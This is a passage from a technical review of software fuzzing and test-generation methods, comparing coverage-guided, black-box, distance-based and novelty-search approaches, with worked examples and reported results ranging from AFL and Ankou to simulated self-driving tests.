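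Only AFL's full rule found a crash, and it found just one, in the second experiment. Zalewski also tried the older approach of evolving a single input to maximise coverage, which did no better than blind fuzzing. This fits the poor result for fitness alone. Both methods use coverage, but neither keeps an input simply because it did something different. The whole comparison used one program, and Zalewski reported no repeated runs.

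*Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering seven Java libraries. Each test used a generator, a small program that builds an input by making random choices, such as how many functions to write and what to put in each. The random version made fresh choices for every input, while in the guided version a fuzzer called Zest stored the choices as a string of bytes, mutated the bytes, and kept the strings whose inputs covered new branches. Both versions ran for three hours, with five repetitions.

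With generators written by people, guidance significantly increased coverage on all seven libraries. The average gain was 40%, but one library gained 229%, so the other six must have averaged only about 8% or 9%. The largest gain was on a decompressor for BZip2 files, whose generator produced random bytes. Almost none of those would pass the decompressor's first checks, so a fuzzer that could keep partial successes had a great advantage. The smallest gain, 3%, was on a compiler for a small version of Python, whose generator already produced programs with consistent types.

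Vikram measured coverage, not bugs. *Parser Knows Best* (2025) reports a small comparison on bugs, in which the database fuzzer *ParserFuzz* found six with coverage feedback and none when it generated queries at random. The guided version could keep a query with one unusual piece of syntax and add another to it, while the random version had to produce the whole combination at once.

Guidance also requires the tester to be able to add recording instructions to the program, and those instructions slow down every run. For this reason, *WuppieFuzz* (2025), which describes a fuzzer for web services, recommends black-box fuzzing when time allows only a quick campaign.

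The advantage of guidance also tends to shrink during a campaign. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, define it as the difference in how many new pieces of code the two kinds of fuzzer find with their next input:

$$\Gamma(n) = [S_G(n+1) - S_G(n)] - [S_B(n+1) - S_B(n)]$$

$S_G(n)$ and $S_B(n)$ are the numbers found by the guided and black-box fuzzers after $n$ inputs. Earlier work found that $\Gamma$ falls over time. Once a guided fuzzer stops finding new coverage, its corpus stops growing, so it is then making random changes to a fixed set of files.

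Guidance also makes it harder to know when to stop. Ecologists use the numbers of species they have seen exactly once and exactly twice to estimate how many they have missed, and testers can do the same with pieces of code. The method assumes that the chance of seeing each species stays fixed. That is true for random search but not for a guided fuzzer, which changes its inputs as it learns. Its estimates of reachable code tend to be too low. One proposal is to wait until the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that guidance no longer matters by then. Attanayake and colleagues have registered a plan to test this with black-box and guided campaigns that start from the same files.

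### The cost of each new discovery

Fuzzing, guided or not, makes new discoveries less and less often as it continues. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 programs and found that the number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of discoveries. Each new bug might require twice as many machines as the one before, or twice as much time.

They explain this with a simple model of black-box fuzzing. If each input has a probability $p_i$ of triggering bug $i$, the expected number of bugs found after $n$ inputs is

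$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

The term $(1-p_i)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ inputs miss bug $i$. Suppose the easiest bug takes 1,000 inputs on average, the next 2,000, the next 4,000, and so on. A fuzzer can then be expected to find about one more bug each time the number of inputs doubles, and the tenth bug takes 512,000 inputs on average. This pattern depends on having a few easy bugs and many rare ones, and would disappear if all bugs were equally hard to find. In simulations with 1,000 bugs whose difficulty varied in this way, Böhme and Falk got curves much like those of the real fuzzers.

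Extra machines help much more with finding the same bugs again than with finding new ones. By their calculation, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find as many known vulnerabilities as one machine finds in five hours and 40 minutes. However, this result follows from their method, because they divided the times from single-machine runs by 512 rather than running 512 machines. That assumes every machine can immediately use every other machine's discoveries.

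That assumption matters for coverage guidance. In a preliminary experiment with up to 32 machines, Böhme and Falk found that guided fuzzers with a shared corpus gained far more coverage from extra machines than black-box fuzzers did. Guided fuzzers with separate corpora did not scale much better than black-box fuzzers. Without sharing, each machine has to rediscover the same intermediate inputs before it can build on them. Even with sharing, each new branch still required exponentially more machines, so keeping novel inputs reduces the number of machines needed but doesn't change the exponential growth.

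Because the last few branches take so long to reach, one fuzzer's lead of one or two per cent in coverage over another at the end of a day may represent many hours of extra fuzzing. The gap between 99.63 and 97.99 in the hit-count experiment could therefore be larger than it looks. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing how long fuzzers take to find the same bugs or reach the same coverage.

### Input shadowing

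AFL's decision to keep or reject an input is final. This leads to *input shadowing*, in which a fuzzer discards a useful input because an earlier one has already produced the same coverage.

Suppose an image reader multiplies a picture's width by its height to calculate how much memory to allocate. If both are very large, the result overflows and the program allocates too little. Until then, the two numbers don't affect which code runs. AFL's first input to reach the multiplication describes a small picture. A later mutant with an enormous width and a small height covers the same edges, so AFL discards it.

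If one mutant in 1,000 is wide enough and one in 1,000 is tall enough, a fuzzer that kept the wide picture would need about 2,000 mutants to trigger the bug, 1,000 for each step. AFL discards the wide picture because it adds no new coverage, so it has to get both changes in the same mutant, which takes about a million mutants.

Luck largely determines which input arrives first. In another run, the wide picture might reach the multiplication first, and AFL would then keep it and discard the small pictures. In *Novelty Not Found* (2025), Schiller and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same program covered much of the same code but varied in how often they ran each block. This variation matters for bugs that need many attempts. If one in 100,000 of the inputs that reach a block triggers a bug there, a run that reaches the block a million times will almost certainly find it, while a run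 that reaches it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance.

Their remedy is to restart the fuzzer periodically and discard what it has learned. On 15 programs, this raised coverage by 9.5% on average and by up to 25.0%. With restarts, the fuzzer also found more bugs and triggered them more consistently across runs. In a later summary of the work, Schiller (2026) argues that such small changes can outperform increasingly complex algorithms.

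Böhme and Falk's results suggest why throwing away a corpus and starting again can help. If each discovery takes twice as long as the last, a six-hour run misses only the discoveries that would come from doubling the running time twice, to a full day. Four six-hour runs give up those late discoveries in exchange for four different sets of early choices. The trade is worse when the fuzzer needs many hours to get past a program's first checks.

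Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reached a similar conclusion with a fuzzer that mutates inputs according to a grammar. According to daily.dev's *On the effectiveness of mutational grammar fuzzing*, a summary of the team's post, the fuzzer tended to build up a corpus of similar inputs. The team periodically restarted its worker machines with empty corpora, and each worker built new inputs independently before exchanging them with a central server that kept all the finds. On libxslt, which transforms XML documents, this method found more unique crashes than one long session, and found them sooner. The best interval between restarts varied by program.

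Lehman and Stanley's distance-based score can reward new combinations of familiar features, but it could have kept the wide picture only if the descriptor included the width or something that depends on it.

### Coverage as a measure of bug finding

Many fuzzing studies report coverage because bugs are rare. If no fuzzer finds a bug in a program, the bug count can't show which fuzzer is better, but coverage can still be measured for every run. Coverage also matters because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. But running the faulty code is often not enough to trigger the bug, as the picture with the overflowing size shows.

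*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reviewed the evidence and recommended coverage only as a secondary measure, after the number of bugs found. It accepted that the two are probably correlated, since guided fuzzers generally beat black-box ones, but warned that the correlation might be weak, in which case a large gain in coverage could mean almost no additional bugs found.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested how well coverage predicts bug finding by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated, but the two measures did not strongly agree on which fuzzer was best. Both findings can hold because a fuzzer that covers more code tends to find more bugs, but when two fuzzers cover nearly the same amount, the one slightly ahead may still find fewer.

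Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to show that a fuzzer works at all, but a poor way to choose between two good ones. Guided and blind fuzzing on GNU patch differed 24-fold in new edges, so that comparison hardly depends on the choice of measure. The hit-count experiment does depend on it, because AFL's usual setting was ahead on coverage and behind on bugs, though the two results came from different sets of programs. PHP is a more extreme case, since the only version that found bugs was the one that failed to increase coverage.

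Bug counts also have problems. They vary a great deal between runs, and a fuzzer can do well on a benchmark because its few known bugs happen to suit it. In *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, Schloegel and colleagues (2024) examined 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce the results of eight. They found that many papers disregarded existing guidelines on statistical tests and systematic errors. Some recent work reports both coverage and bug counts. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025), for example, uses both to evaluate a new method for choosing mutations.

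### Fuzzing beside language models

Language models can now do several jobs that fuzzers used to do by trial and error. For example, a model given the source code of the BZip2 decompressor can identify the header the decompressor requires and write a generator that always includes it. The fuzzer then doesn't need to discover the header through a long series of partial successes.

Vikram tested how much coverage guidance adds here. For each of the seven Java libraries, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had up to an hour to read the library, write a generator, try it and improve it. Each generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the agent version. The agents' generators covered significantly more code than the human-written ones on four of the seven libraries.

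Coverage guidance had helped the human-written generators significantly on all seven libraries, but it gave no significant gain on any library with the three versions of the agent, changing average coverage by −0.1%, 0.8% and 2.0%. Vikram concludes that a good generator makes coverage guidance largely unnecessary.

The results for BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, complicate that explanation. The agents' generators covered 54% less code than the human-written one, which used the library's own tools to build valid files. The agents' generators wrote files byte by byte, and the parser rejected many of them. If guidance is unnecessary only when a generator is good, it should have helped here, but it made no significant difference. Zest may work badly with the agents' more complicated generators, because changing an early choice can rearrange everything that follows and destroy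 the useful part of an input. The experiment could also have missed modest gains because it had only five repetitions.

The experiment still used coverage as information for the agent. Two versions of the agent received a report on how often inputs took each side of important branches in the code. For example, 822 inputs reached a check on the plus sign in the small Python compiler, but only 24 of them added two lists with different element types and so reached most of the code behind the check. An agent that reads this can deliberately write more programs of that kind. Revisions increased coverage in 74% of runs, but the final generators were no better overall than those of the agent without the report, which could already inspect its inputs and the fuzzer's ordinary statistics.

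Other systems use models to supply material for a conventional fuzzer. OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes harnesses, the short programs that pass a fuzzer's bytes to a library's functions, and several of its harnesses are now in open-source projects. New harnesses let a fuzzer test more code, because it can explore only the code that its harness calls. PromptFuzz also writes harnesses, and it uses coverage to decide which functions the next one should call. ChatAFL asks a model for better starting messages when it tests network protocols. Vikram, who describes all three, also cites research showing that inputs written directly by models are often invalid or too similar to one another. A novelty rule can deal with the second problem by discarding repeats and continuing to mutate the rest.

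Coverage guidance remains standard in fuzzers for JavaScript engines. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) found it in 15 of the 19 fuzzers it examined. One of these, CovRL-Fuzz, uses coverage as the main reward for training a language model to mutate programs, so novelty affects how the fuzzer makes new inputs as well as which ones it keeps. The same study describes coverage alone as inefficient and notes that many of the fuzzers combine it with other methods, such as mutations designed to preserve useful aspects of the starting programs.

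Fuzzers can also test the code that language models write. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) recommends generating test inputs with coverage-guided fuzzing instead of asking a model for them. Its method, differential testing, runs several programs for the same task on the same input and compares their outputs. Random inputs tend to exercise the same common branches, where the programs are likely to agree. Coverage guidance leads the search to rarer branches, where a disagreement reveals an error even if nothing crashes.

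## Measuring the distance between inputs and between executions

AFL's yes-or-no rule ignores how much a mutant differs from earlier inputs, but testers can measure that difference as a distance. They measure distance either between inputs, such as two files or two sets of simulator settings, or between executions, by comparing records of what the program did. Testers can use input distance to rule out a test before running it, but they can calculate execution distance only after the run.

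### Spreading tests over the input space

The main method based on input distance is *adaptive random testing*. It dates from 2001, and Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, covered 140 papers on it published up to 2017. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the basic version:

1. Run one random test.
2. Draw ten more tests at random as candidates, without running them.
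3. Find the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which that distance is largest. If it passes, add it to the earlier tests and return to step 2.

Suppose a program takes one number between 0 and 1. The tester has tried 0.1 and 0.5, and the candidates are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.95. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.45, so the tester runs 0.95.

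Adaptive random testing is equivalent to using Lehman and Stanley's novelty score with a single neighbour, applied to inputs instead of behaviours, and adding every test to the archive. But it doesn't derive new tests from old ones, so it can't build up a complicated input in steps as AFL does.

The method relies on failures lying close together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a program takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, between 0 and 10. It should check whether $x + y > 4$, but the programmer typed 3 instead of 4. The program fails only when the sum is above 3 and no more than 4, and these inputs form a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the input space. If the test (2.2, 2.2) has passed, (2.1, 2.1) will probably pass too, so a test farther away is a better use of the next run.

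Failure regions can also be compact blocks or scattered points. Spreading tests out should help with strips and blocks, which are more common according to earlier studies cited by Huang and colleagues. It can't help with isolated points, because the result of one test then doesn't help predict the results of nearby tests.

Chen and colleagues tried adaptive random testing on 12 published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements, into which they had inserted errors. They counted the tests needed to find the first failure and averaged the count over 3,000 repetitions. The method needed fewer tests than random search on all 12 programs. The reduction was between 34% and 52% on nine programs, 11% on another, and less than 2% on the remaining two, which is within the margin of error. The largest reduction was on a program with four inputs, where the average fell from 1,431 tests to 686.

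### What choosing a test costs

These results measure the number of tests and exclude the time spent choosing them. Chen and colleagues noted that this time grows with the square of the number of tests, but described the overhead as insignificant.

Arcuri and Briand (2011) concluded in *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?* that the overhead of adaptive random testing probably rules it out in most situations. They used nearly ten trillion test cases and 3,727 mutated programs, each a copy of a program with a small deliberate error.

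One of their subjects was a small program that takes the lengths of three sides and classifies the triangle. In *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) recount the result for a mutant that failed on about one input in 66,000. Random search found the fault in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, nearly 280,000 times as long. The two methods didn't differ significantly in the number of tests they needed.

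Choosing the next test from ten candidates takes $10i$ distance calculations when there are $i$ earlier tests. Choosing 1,000 tests this way takes about 5 million calculations, and choosing 33,000 takes about 5.5 billion.

To be generous to the method, Arcuri and Briand supposed that it halves the number of tests. If it needs $n$ tests where random search needs $2n$, it saves $n$ runs. With $c$ candidates at each step, it saves time overall only if

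$$\frac{t_{\text{run}}}{t_{\text{dist}}} > \frac{c\,(n-1)}{2}$$

Here $t_{\text{run}}$ is the time for one run of the program and $t_{\text{dist}}$ is the time for one distance calculation. For the triangle mutant, $n$ is about 33,000 and $c$ is 10, so a run would have to take about 165,000 times as long as a distance calculation. Random search ran each test in well under a microsecond, about as long as a distance calculation might take.

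Rarer failures make the condition harder to meet because the method then needs more computation. If one input in 1,000 fails, a run needs to take only about 2,500 times as long as a distance calculation. But when failures are that common, random search also finds one quickly, and Arcuri and Briand proved that the advantage of spreading tests out shrinks as the failure rate rises.

They also criticised the earlier evidence because most studies had used a few programs with unrealistically high failure rates and had counted tests instead of measuring time. The programs that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, failed on between one input in 3,000 and one in 550.

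Adaptive random testing did have an advantage when the tester could run only 15 to 50 tests, as might happen when a person has to check every result. The distance calculations take almost no time for so few tests. However, the chance of finding the fault stayed low. At a failure rate of one in 66,000, 50 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and doubling that chance still leaves it below 0.2%.

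In *Testing insights*, Bertrand Meyer (2011), who works on automated testing, rejects any conclusion about testing that rests on artificial faults such as mutants, and says that his own group works only with mistakes programmers really made. The objection also applies to the early results in favour of the method, which relied on inserted errors too. It is weaker against the argument about how much computation the method needs, because the number of distance calculations doesn't depend on where a fault came from.

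### Cheaper distance calculations

Several later methods reduce the number of comparisons. Some discard old tests, and others divide the input space into regions and draw tests from each. KDFC-ART stores earlier tests in a tree so that it can skip most of the distant ones. Biagiola and colleagues point out that it may still have to search the whole tree in the worst case, and that it handles only fixed-length lists of numbers. *SWFC-ART* (2021) proposes searching for an approximate nearest neighbour, which should save the most time when a program has many inputs.

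Biagiola and colleagues treat each test as a string and keep one running count of the short sequences, called Q-grams, found in the tests so far. This avoids comparing tests with one another. In the experiments, each Q-gram was a pair of neighbouring items.

Suppose the earlier tests are the strings "aba", "abb" and "bc". The pair "ab" has occurred twice, and "ba", "bb" and "bc" once each. To score a candidate, the method adds its pairs to the count and calculates the entropy, which is highest when many different pairs occur about equally often:

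$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is pair $i$'s share of the total. The candidate "abc" would change the counts to 3, 1, 1 and 2, which gives an entropy of 1.84. The candidate "aab" would add a new pair, "aa", and change the counts to 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an entropy of 2.13. The method therefore runs "aab".

Like AFL's coverage table, the count merges everything seen so far into one record, so the number of comparisons per candidate doesn't grow with the number of tests. Neither record shows which pairs occurred together. If we assume that spreading tests out halves the number needed, a run now has to take only ten times as long as an entropy calculation.

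Biagiola and colleagues first tried this on a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome, with an inserted fault whose failure rate they could set. They timed the function with and without a 10-millisecond delay added to each run.

| Failure rate | Method | Tests to first failure | Time without delay | Time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Random search | 985 | 0.10 s | 13.5 s |
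| 1 in 1,000 | Edit distance | 252 | 70 s | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | Pair counts | 168 | 0.46 s | 3.3 s |
| 1 in 66,000 | Random search | 63,816 | 3,103 s | 6,038 s |
| 1 in 66,000 | Pair counts | 6,191 | 5,260 s | 2,521 s |

Edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another, became impractical to calculate for every pair of tests at the lower failure rates. When failures were rarest, pair counting needed about a tenth as many tests as random search, but it saved time only with the delay. When one input in 100 failed, it needed 123 tests, compared with 100 for random search. The tenfold saving comes from one function with one kind of fault and is far larger than the halving assumed earlier, so testers shouldn't expect it elsewhere.

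The same researchers then tested six web applications. Each test was a sequence of actions, such as opening a form and adding a customer. The researchers measured how many of the possible transitions between pages the tests covered. Every method had eight hours per application and five repetitions. Methods that used distance or pair counts chose from 30 candidates at each step. The table gives averages over the six applications, with pair counts taken over actions alone.

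| | Random search | Edit distance | Pair counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose a test | 0.02 s | 16.72 s | 0.51 s |
| Time to run it | 4.19 s | 5.04 s | 3.97 s |
| Tests run | 3,877 | 1,162 | 3,807 |
| Transitions covered | 83.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |
| Transitions no other method covered | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.70 |

With edit distance, choosing tests took up most of the eight-hour session. The chosen tests were also long, averaging 65 steps compared with 39 for random search, because a long sequence has more room to differ from the others. With pair counting, the chosen tests became shorter as the session went on, because repeating familiar actions doesn't raise the entropy.

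Random search had the highest coverage on the two simplest applications, but not significantly. On three of the four harder ones, pair counting covered significantly more than either alternative, using actions alone or actions together with their input values. The largest gain was on the phoenix application, from 76% to 90%. According to the paper's summary, pair counting covered four times as many unique targets as random search, but that means 1.7 transitions per run instead of 0.4. The paper doesn't report how many bugs the tests found.

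### Novelty search over input values

Boussaa and colleagues brought Lehman and Stanley's algorithm to unit testing, in which each test calls individual functions. Boussaa, Barais and colleagues (2015), in *A Novelty Search Approach for Automatic Test Data Generation*, describe a search for argument values to pass to Java functions, such as those in a mathematics library. Each candidate is a test suite containing values for every function in a set. The distance between suites $t_1$ and $t_2$ is the sum of the differences between corresponding values:

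$$\text{dist}(t_1,t_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \left|t_1(M_i,P_j) - t_2(M_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here $t_1(M_i,P_j)$ is the value that the first suite passes as argument $j$ of function $i$, $m$ is the number of functions and $p$ is the number of arguments. For text, the method uses edit distance. The novelty score uses the 20 nearest neighbours and ranges from 0 to 100. Suites that score above 50 enter the archive and become parents. The search also records how many of the program's statements each suite runs and sets aside the suites with high coverage, but it does not use coverage to choose parents.

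They planned runs of 1,000 generations with 100 suites each. They left a comparison with random and goal-guided search to future work, so the paper gives no evidence that the method finds more than either.

The distance between two inputs may not reflect how differently a program runs on them. An absolute-value function, for example, runs the same code for 10 and 1,000,000 but different code for −1 and 1. A search that rewards distance between values will keep trying larger numbers, whereas Lehman and Stanley's descriptor would record what the function did.

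Bogdan Marculescu, Robert Feldt and Richard Torkar compared novelty search with differential evolution, a goal-guided method that makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. They also included feature-map search, which divides the behaviours into a grid and tries to fill every cell with its best example. They measured how much of the behaviour space each search covered, and the two exploratory methods reached many behaviours that differential evolution missed. As with the web applications, wider coverage doesn't necessarily mean more bugs.

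### Ankou and the distance between executions

The fuzzer Ankou (Manès, Kim and Cha, 2020) replaces AFL's rule for deciding which inputs to keep with one based on the distance between executions. It represents each run as a list of how often the program took each branch. AFL already collects these counts, but Ankou compares a new run with individual earlier runs instead of one merged table.

This lets Ankou detect new combinations, such as the colour picture with a comment, which AFL may discard once earlier inputs have covered each feature separately. If one branch handles colour and another handles comments, the earlier pictures have counts of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new picture has counts of (1, 1), a distance of 1 from each, so Ankou can treat it as new.

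The score is the straight-line distance from a new run to the nearest one in the corpus:

$$\Delta(t) = \min_{i \in C} \lVert x(t) - x(i) \rVert$$

Here $x(t)$ is the list of branch counts for test $t$, and $C$ is the corpus. In an example from Manès and colleagues, the corpus contains runs with counts (1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1). A new run with counts (1, 0, 2) is 1 away from the nearest run in the corpus, and one with counts (0, 3, 3) is 2.45 away. Neither reaches a new branch, but the second adds more to the corpus.

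As defined, the score is sensitive to loops. Running a loop 100 more times moves an execution by 100, while running a branch for the first time may move it by only 1. AFL's buckets prevent large counts from dominating.

Calculating the distance directly is slow. A corpus can contain thousands of inputs and a program thousands of branches, so each mutant could require millions of subtractions. Ankou reduces the work with a form of *principal component analysis*, which finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most. For example, if two branches nearly always run together, one number can replace both counts. In an illustration with 30 runs and two branches, Manès and colleagues replace the two counts with one number and keep 89% of the variance.

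The standard analysis took about an hour for 5,000 inputs, far too long for a fuzzer that needs to update it constantly. Ankou therefore uses an approximation:

1. Start with a standard analysis of the initial corpus.
2. After each run, update an estimate of how the branch counts vary together, giving slightly more weight to recent runs.
3. Add a direction if the existing ones describe a run worse than any other in the past minute.
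4. Once a minute, repeat the standard analysis on this short list of directions and keep only the most useful ones.

The approximation lost about 18% of the variance on average over 150 programs. On a sample of 24, fuzzing with the approximation was 13.2 times faster than fuzzing with the full distance and found 11.8 times as many crashes.

Ankou also needs a threshold for how far a new run must be from those in the corpus. A threshold that is too low fills the corpus with near-copies, while one that is too high keeps every new input out. Ankou uses the smallest distance between the runs of any two inputs in the corpus. Suppose the corpus has three inputs and each run is described by one number, with values of 0, 4 and 10. The smallest distance is 4, so Ankou rejects a run at 7, which is only 3 from its nearest neighbours, and accepts one at 15, which is 5 away.

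Once the corpus reaches 1,000 inputs, Ankou removes one of the most crowded inputs before it adds another. An early version without this mechanism ran out of memory within minutes. In the example, dropping the input at 4 would leave 0, 10 and 15, and the threshold would rise to 5. The corpus therefore spreads out over time, which is closer to Lehman and Stanley's search than AFL's permanent corpus is. But Ankou can throw away an input that would have led to a bug later.

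### Does the distance find more bugs?

In the cleanest comparison, Manès and colleagues ran Ankou against a version of it that used only branch coverage, without the distance measure, on 24 programs for 24 hours, with six repetitions. Ankou found 1.5 times as many unique crashes, although it ran 51% fewer tests. The difference was significant on six programs, and Ankou was ahead on five of them. Branch coverage differed by less than 1.5% on average, so the additional crashes came from running much the same code in different ways.

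Manès and colleagues also compared Ankou with AFL on 150 programs from 24 software packages. Ankou ran 35% fewer tests per second, but covered 1.27% more branches and found 1.94 times as many unique crashes. The crash figure exaggerates Ankou's advantage because they counted any two crashes that ran different branches as different. A fuzzer that looks for unusual combinations of branches will therefore collect more versions of the same bug.

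Grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them gives a closer estimate of the number of bugs. By this measure, Ankou found 752 bugs, 1.4 times as many as the 532 AFL found. Ankou missed 253 of AFL's 532, so a tester who replaced AFL with Ankou would have lost nearly half of what AFL found.

Most of the lead also came from two packages. Ankou found 143 more bugs than AFL in libsass, which processes style sheets, and 69 more in the statistics program pspp, which together make up 212 of the overall difference of 220. Ankou was ahead on nine packages and AFL on seven, and they tied on the rest. The results support running a distance-based fuzzer alongside AFL more than replacing it. They also don't isolate the effect of the distance measure, because Ankou is a simplified rewrite of AFL that chooses inputs from its corpus at random.

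### Measuring diversity with Hill numbers

A tester may also want to know how varied a whole campaign was. Branch coverage gives a poor answer, because it counts a branch that ran once the same as one that thousands of different inputs exercised. Nguyen and Grunske, in *BeDivFuzz*, borrow a measure from ecology called the *Hill number*. They treat each branch as a species and count how many distinct execution paths included it. The Hill number of order $q$ is

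$$D(q) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of branches covered, and $p_i$ is branch $i$'s share of the total count. With $q = 0$, the formula gives $S$. Larger values of $q$ give more weight to common branches. The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, where the exponential of the entropy (calculated with natural logarithms) takes its place.

Suppose two fuzzers each cover four branches. The first spreads its paths evenly, with 25% on each branch. The second puts 70% on one branch and 10% on each of the others.

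| | $D(0)$ | $D(1)$ | $D(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shares of 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |

Both fuzzers have the same coverage, but the second fuzzer's $D(2)$ of 1.92 means its testing was about as varied as if it had covered two branches evenly. On a real program, a fuzzer usually can't get the highest possible score, because every input has to pass through some of the same code.

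BeDivFuzz, Nguyen and Grunske's fuzzer, tries to raise these numbers without calculating distances. It extends Zest, which mutates the choices an input generator makes, and separates choices that affect an input's structure from those that only fill in values. In a tree of numbers, whether a node has children is a structural choice, and the number stored in it is a value. BeDivFuzz records how often each type of mutation leads to a new execution path and usually picks the more successful type. One version keeps an input only if it is valid, covers new code and has a structure not yet in the corpus.

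Nguyen and Grunske compared BeDivFuzz with three other methods on six Java programs, with 30 repetitions. QuickCheck serves as random search, drawing inputs at random from the same generator. Zest adds coverage guidance, and RLCheck uses reinforcement learning to produce varied, valid inputs. After an hour, BeDivFuzz had significantly higher $D(1)$ and $D(2)$ than all three on four of the six programs. On two of those four, the JavaScript tools Rhino and Closure, QuickCheck had covered more branches than BeDivFuzz.

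Greater diversity didn't lead to more bugs. In 24-hour runs, Zest found nine distinct crashes, BeDivFuzz and QuickCheck found eight each, and RLCheck found four. The table shows, for some of these crashes, the average time in minutes to find each one and the share of runs that found it. The BeDivFuzz column is for the version that looks for new structures.

| Crash | QuickCheck | Zest | BeDivFuzz |
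|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, string index | 3 (100%) | 82 (100%) | 473 (73%) |
| Closure, null pointer | 4 (100%) | 149 (100%) | 347 (100%) |
| Rhino, verification error | 6 (100%) | 212 (100%) | 452 (83%) |
| Rhino, array index | – | 960 (16%) | – |
| Nashorn, assertion error | 125 (100%) | 487 (66%) | 48 (100%) |

Random search found most of the crashes much faster than BeDivFuzz did, though not the one in Nashorn, another JavaScript tool. Nguyen and Grunske suggest that completely random mutations produce more of the odd cases that cause crashes. Speed may also matter, because recording coverage made the programs 10 to 100 times slower. As in Vikram's experiments, a generator that already produces valid inputs gives random search a strong start.

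### When a distance repays its cost

Whether input distance saves time depends on the length of a run and on how many earlier tests the method compares with each candidate. In the web applications, there were 30 candidates and an average of about 580 earlier tests, so edit distance needed about 17,400 calculations to choose one test. Each choice took 16.7 seconds, or about a millisecond per calculation. A run took about 5,000 times as long as one calculation, but by Arcuri and Briand's formula it would have had to take about 17,400 times as long for the method to save time, even if the method had halved the number of tests.

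The time spent calculating distances matters less when runs are long and distances are simple. Suppose a simulator takes a minute per run, each scenario has ten settings, and comparing two scenarios takes a microsecond. With ten candidates and 10,000 earlier scenarios, choosing the next one takes 0.1 seconds, so the method has to save only one run in 600 to make up for that time. Arcuri and Briand's objection is therefore strong for small, fast functions but weak for simulators.

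Execution distance can only be calculated after a test has run, so it can't save the time spent on that test. It has to make up for the time it adds by helping the fuzzer choose better parents for later tests. If calculating the distance halves the number of tests, each test has to find twice as much. Ankou met this condition because it found about three times as many crashes per test as its coverage-only version. Without the approximation that sped up the calculation, each test would have had to find many times more.

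A fuzzer can also save time by measuring fewer inputs. DiPri, an add-on for AFL++ and Zest, lets the fuzzer decide as usual which inputs to keep. It then calculates the distances among those inputs and prioritizes the ones farthest from the others. AFL may keep only one input in about 13,000, so a fuzzer that uses distance only to order the corpus can use a measure thousands of times slower than a fuzzer that scores every mutant could.

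In a simulator, even scoring every run takes little time compared with the runs themselves. If each comparison takes a microsecond, comparing a descriptor of ten numbers with 10,000 stored ones takes about 10 milliseconds, less than 1/5,000 of a one-minute run. A tester can therefore use a much more elaborate distance, provided that it separates the behaviours that matter.

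## Searching a simulator for new behaviour

Simulated drives are slow, so a tester can run very few of them. Fierbeck (2019), in *Comparing novelty search and multi-objective search for testing self-driving car software*, used roads that took two minutes to drive on average, so one computer could finish about 180 drives in six hours. AFL can make millions of runs in that time and still work if nearly all of them reveal nothing useful, but a search limited to 180 drives needs much more information from each one.

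Code coverage doesn't help when a neural network drives the car. The network performs the same multiplications and additions on every camera image, whether the car is staying in its lane or leaving it, so a single image covers nearly all the code. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) explain in *DeepHyperion* that the problem arises because part of such a system's logic comes from its training data instead of its code. The tester therefore has to describe what the car did.

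The search also has to produce scenarios that make sense. Random bytes are a fair test of an image reader, which should reject them without crashing, but a tester learns nothing about a lane-keeping system from a road that crosses itself. The oracle is also partly a matter of judgement, because a failure is now a broken safety rule and the tester has to set the rule's limits, such as whether a car may touch the line for a tenth of a second.

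### From road to archive

Suppose the system under test has to keep a car in a lane four metres wide. One cycle of novelty search might go as follows:

1. Change the scenario. The road is a short list of points, and the simulator draws a smooth curve through them. The search moves one point by a few metres, then checks that the road still fits on the map and doesn't cross itself. If it fails the check, the search tries another change.
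2. Drive the road. The simulator sends the system a camera image, receives a command, moves the car and repeats. Fierbeck's set-up did this every 250 milliseconds, which makes 480 decisions in two minutes. The result is a trajectory, a record of the car's position and speed at each moment.
3. Apply the oracle. If the centre of the car was ever more than two metres from the centre of the lane, the test failed and the tester saves it.
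4. Calculate the descriptor. In this drive the car drifted 0.8 metres at most, and its hardest braking was 4 metres per second squared. Dividing by the largest values the tester expects, 2 and 8, gives (0.40, 0.50).
5. Calculate the novelty score. The archive holds (0.10, 0.10), (0.40, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.50), which are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 away. With two nearest neighbours, the score is the average of 0.20 and 0.30, or 0.25.
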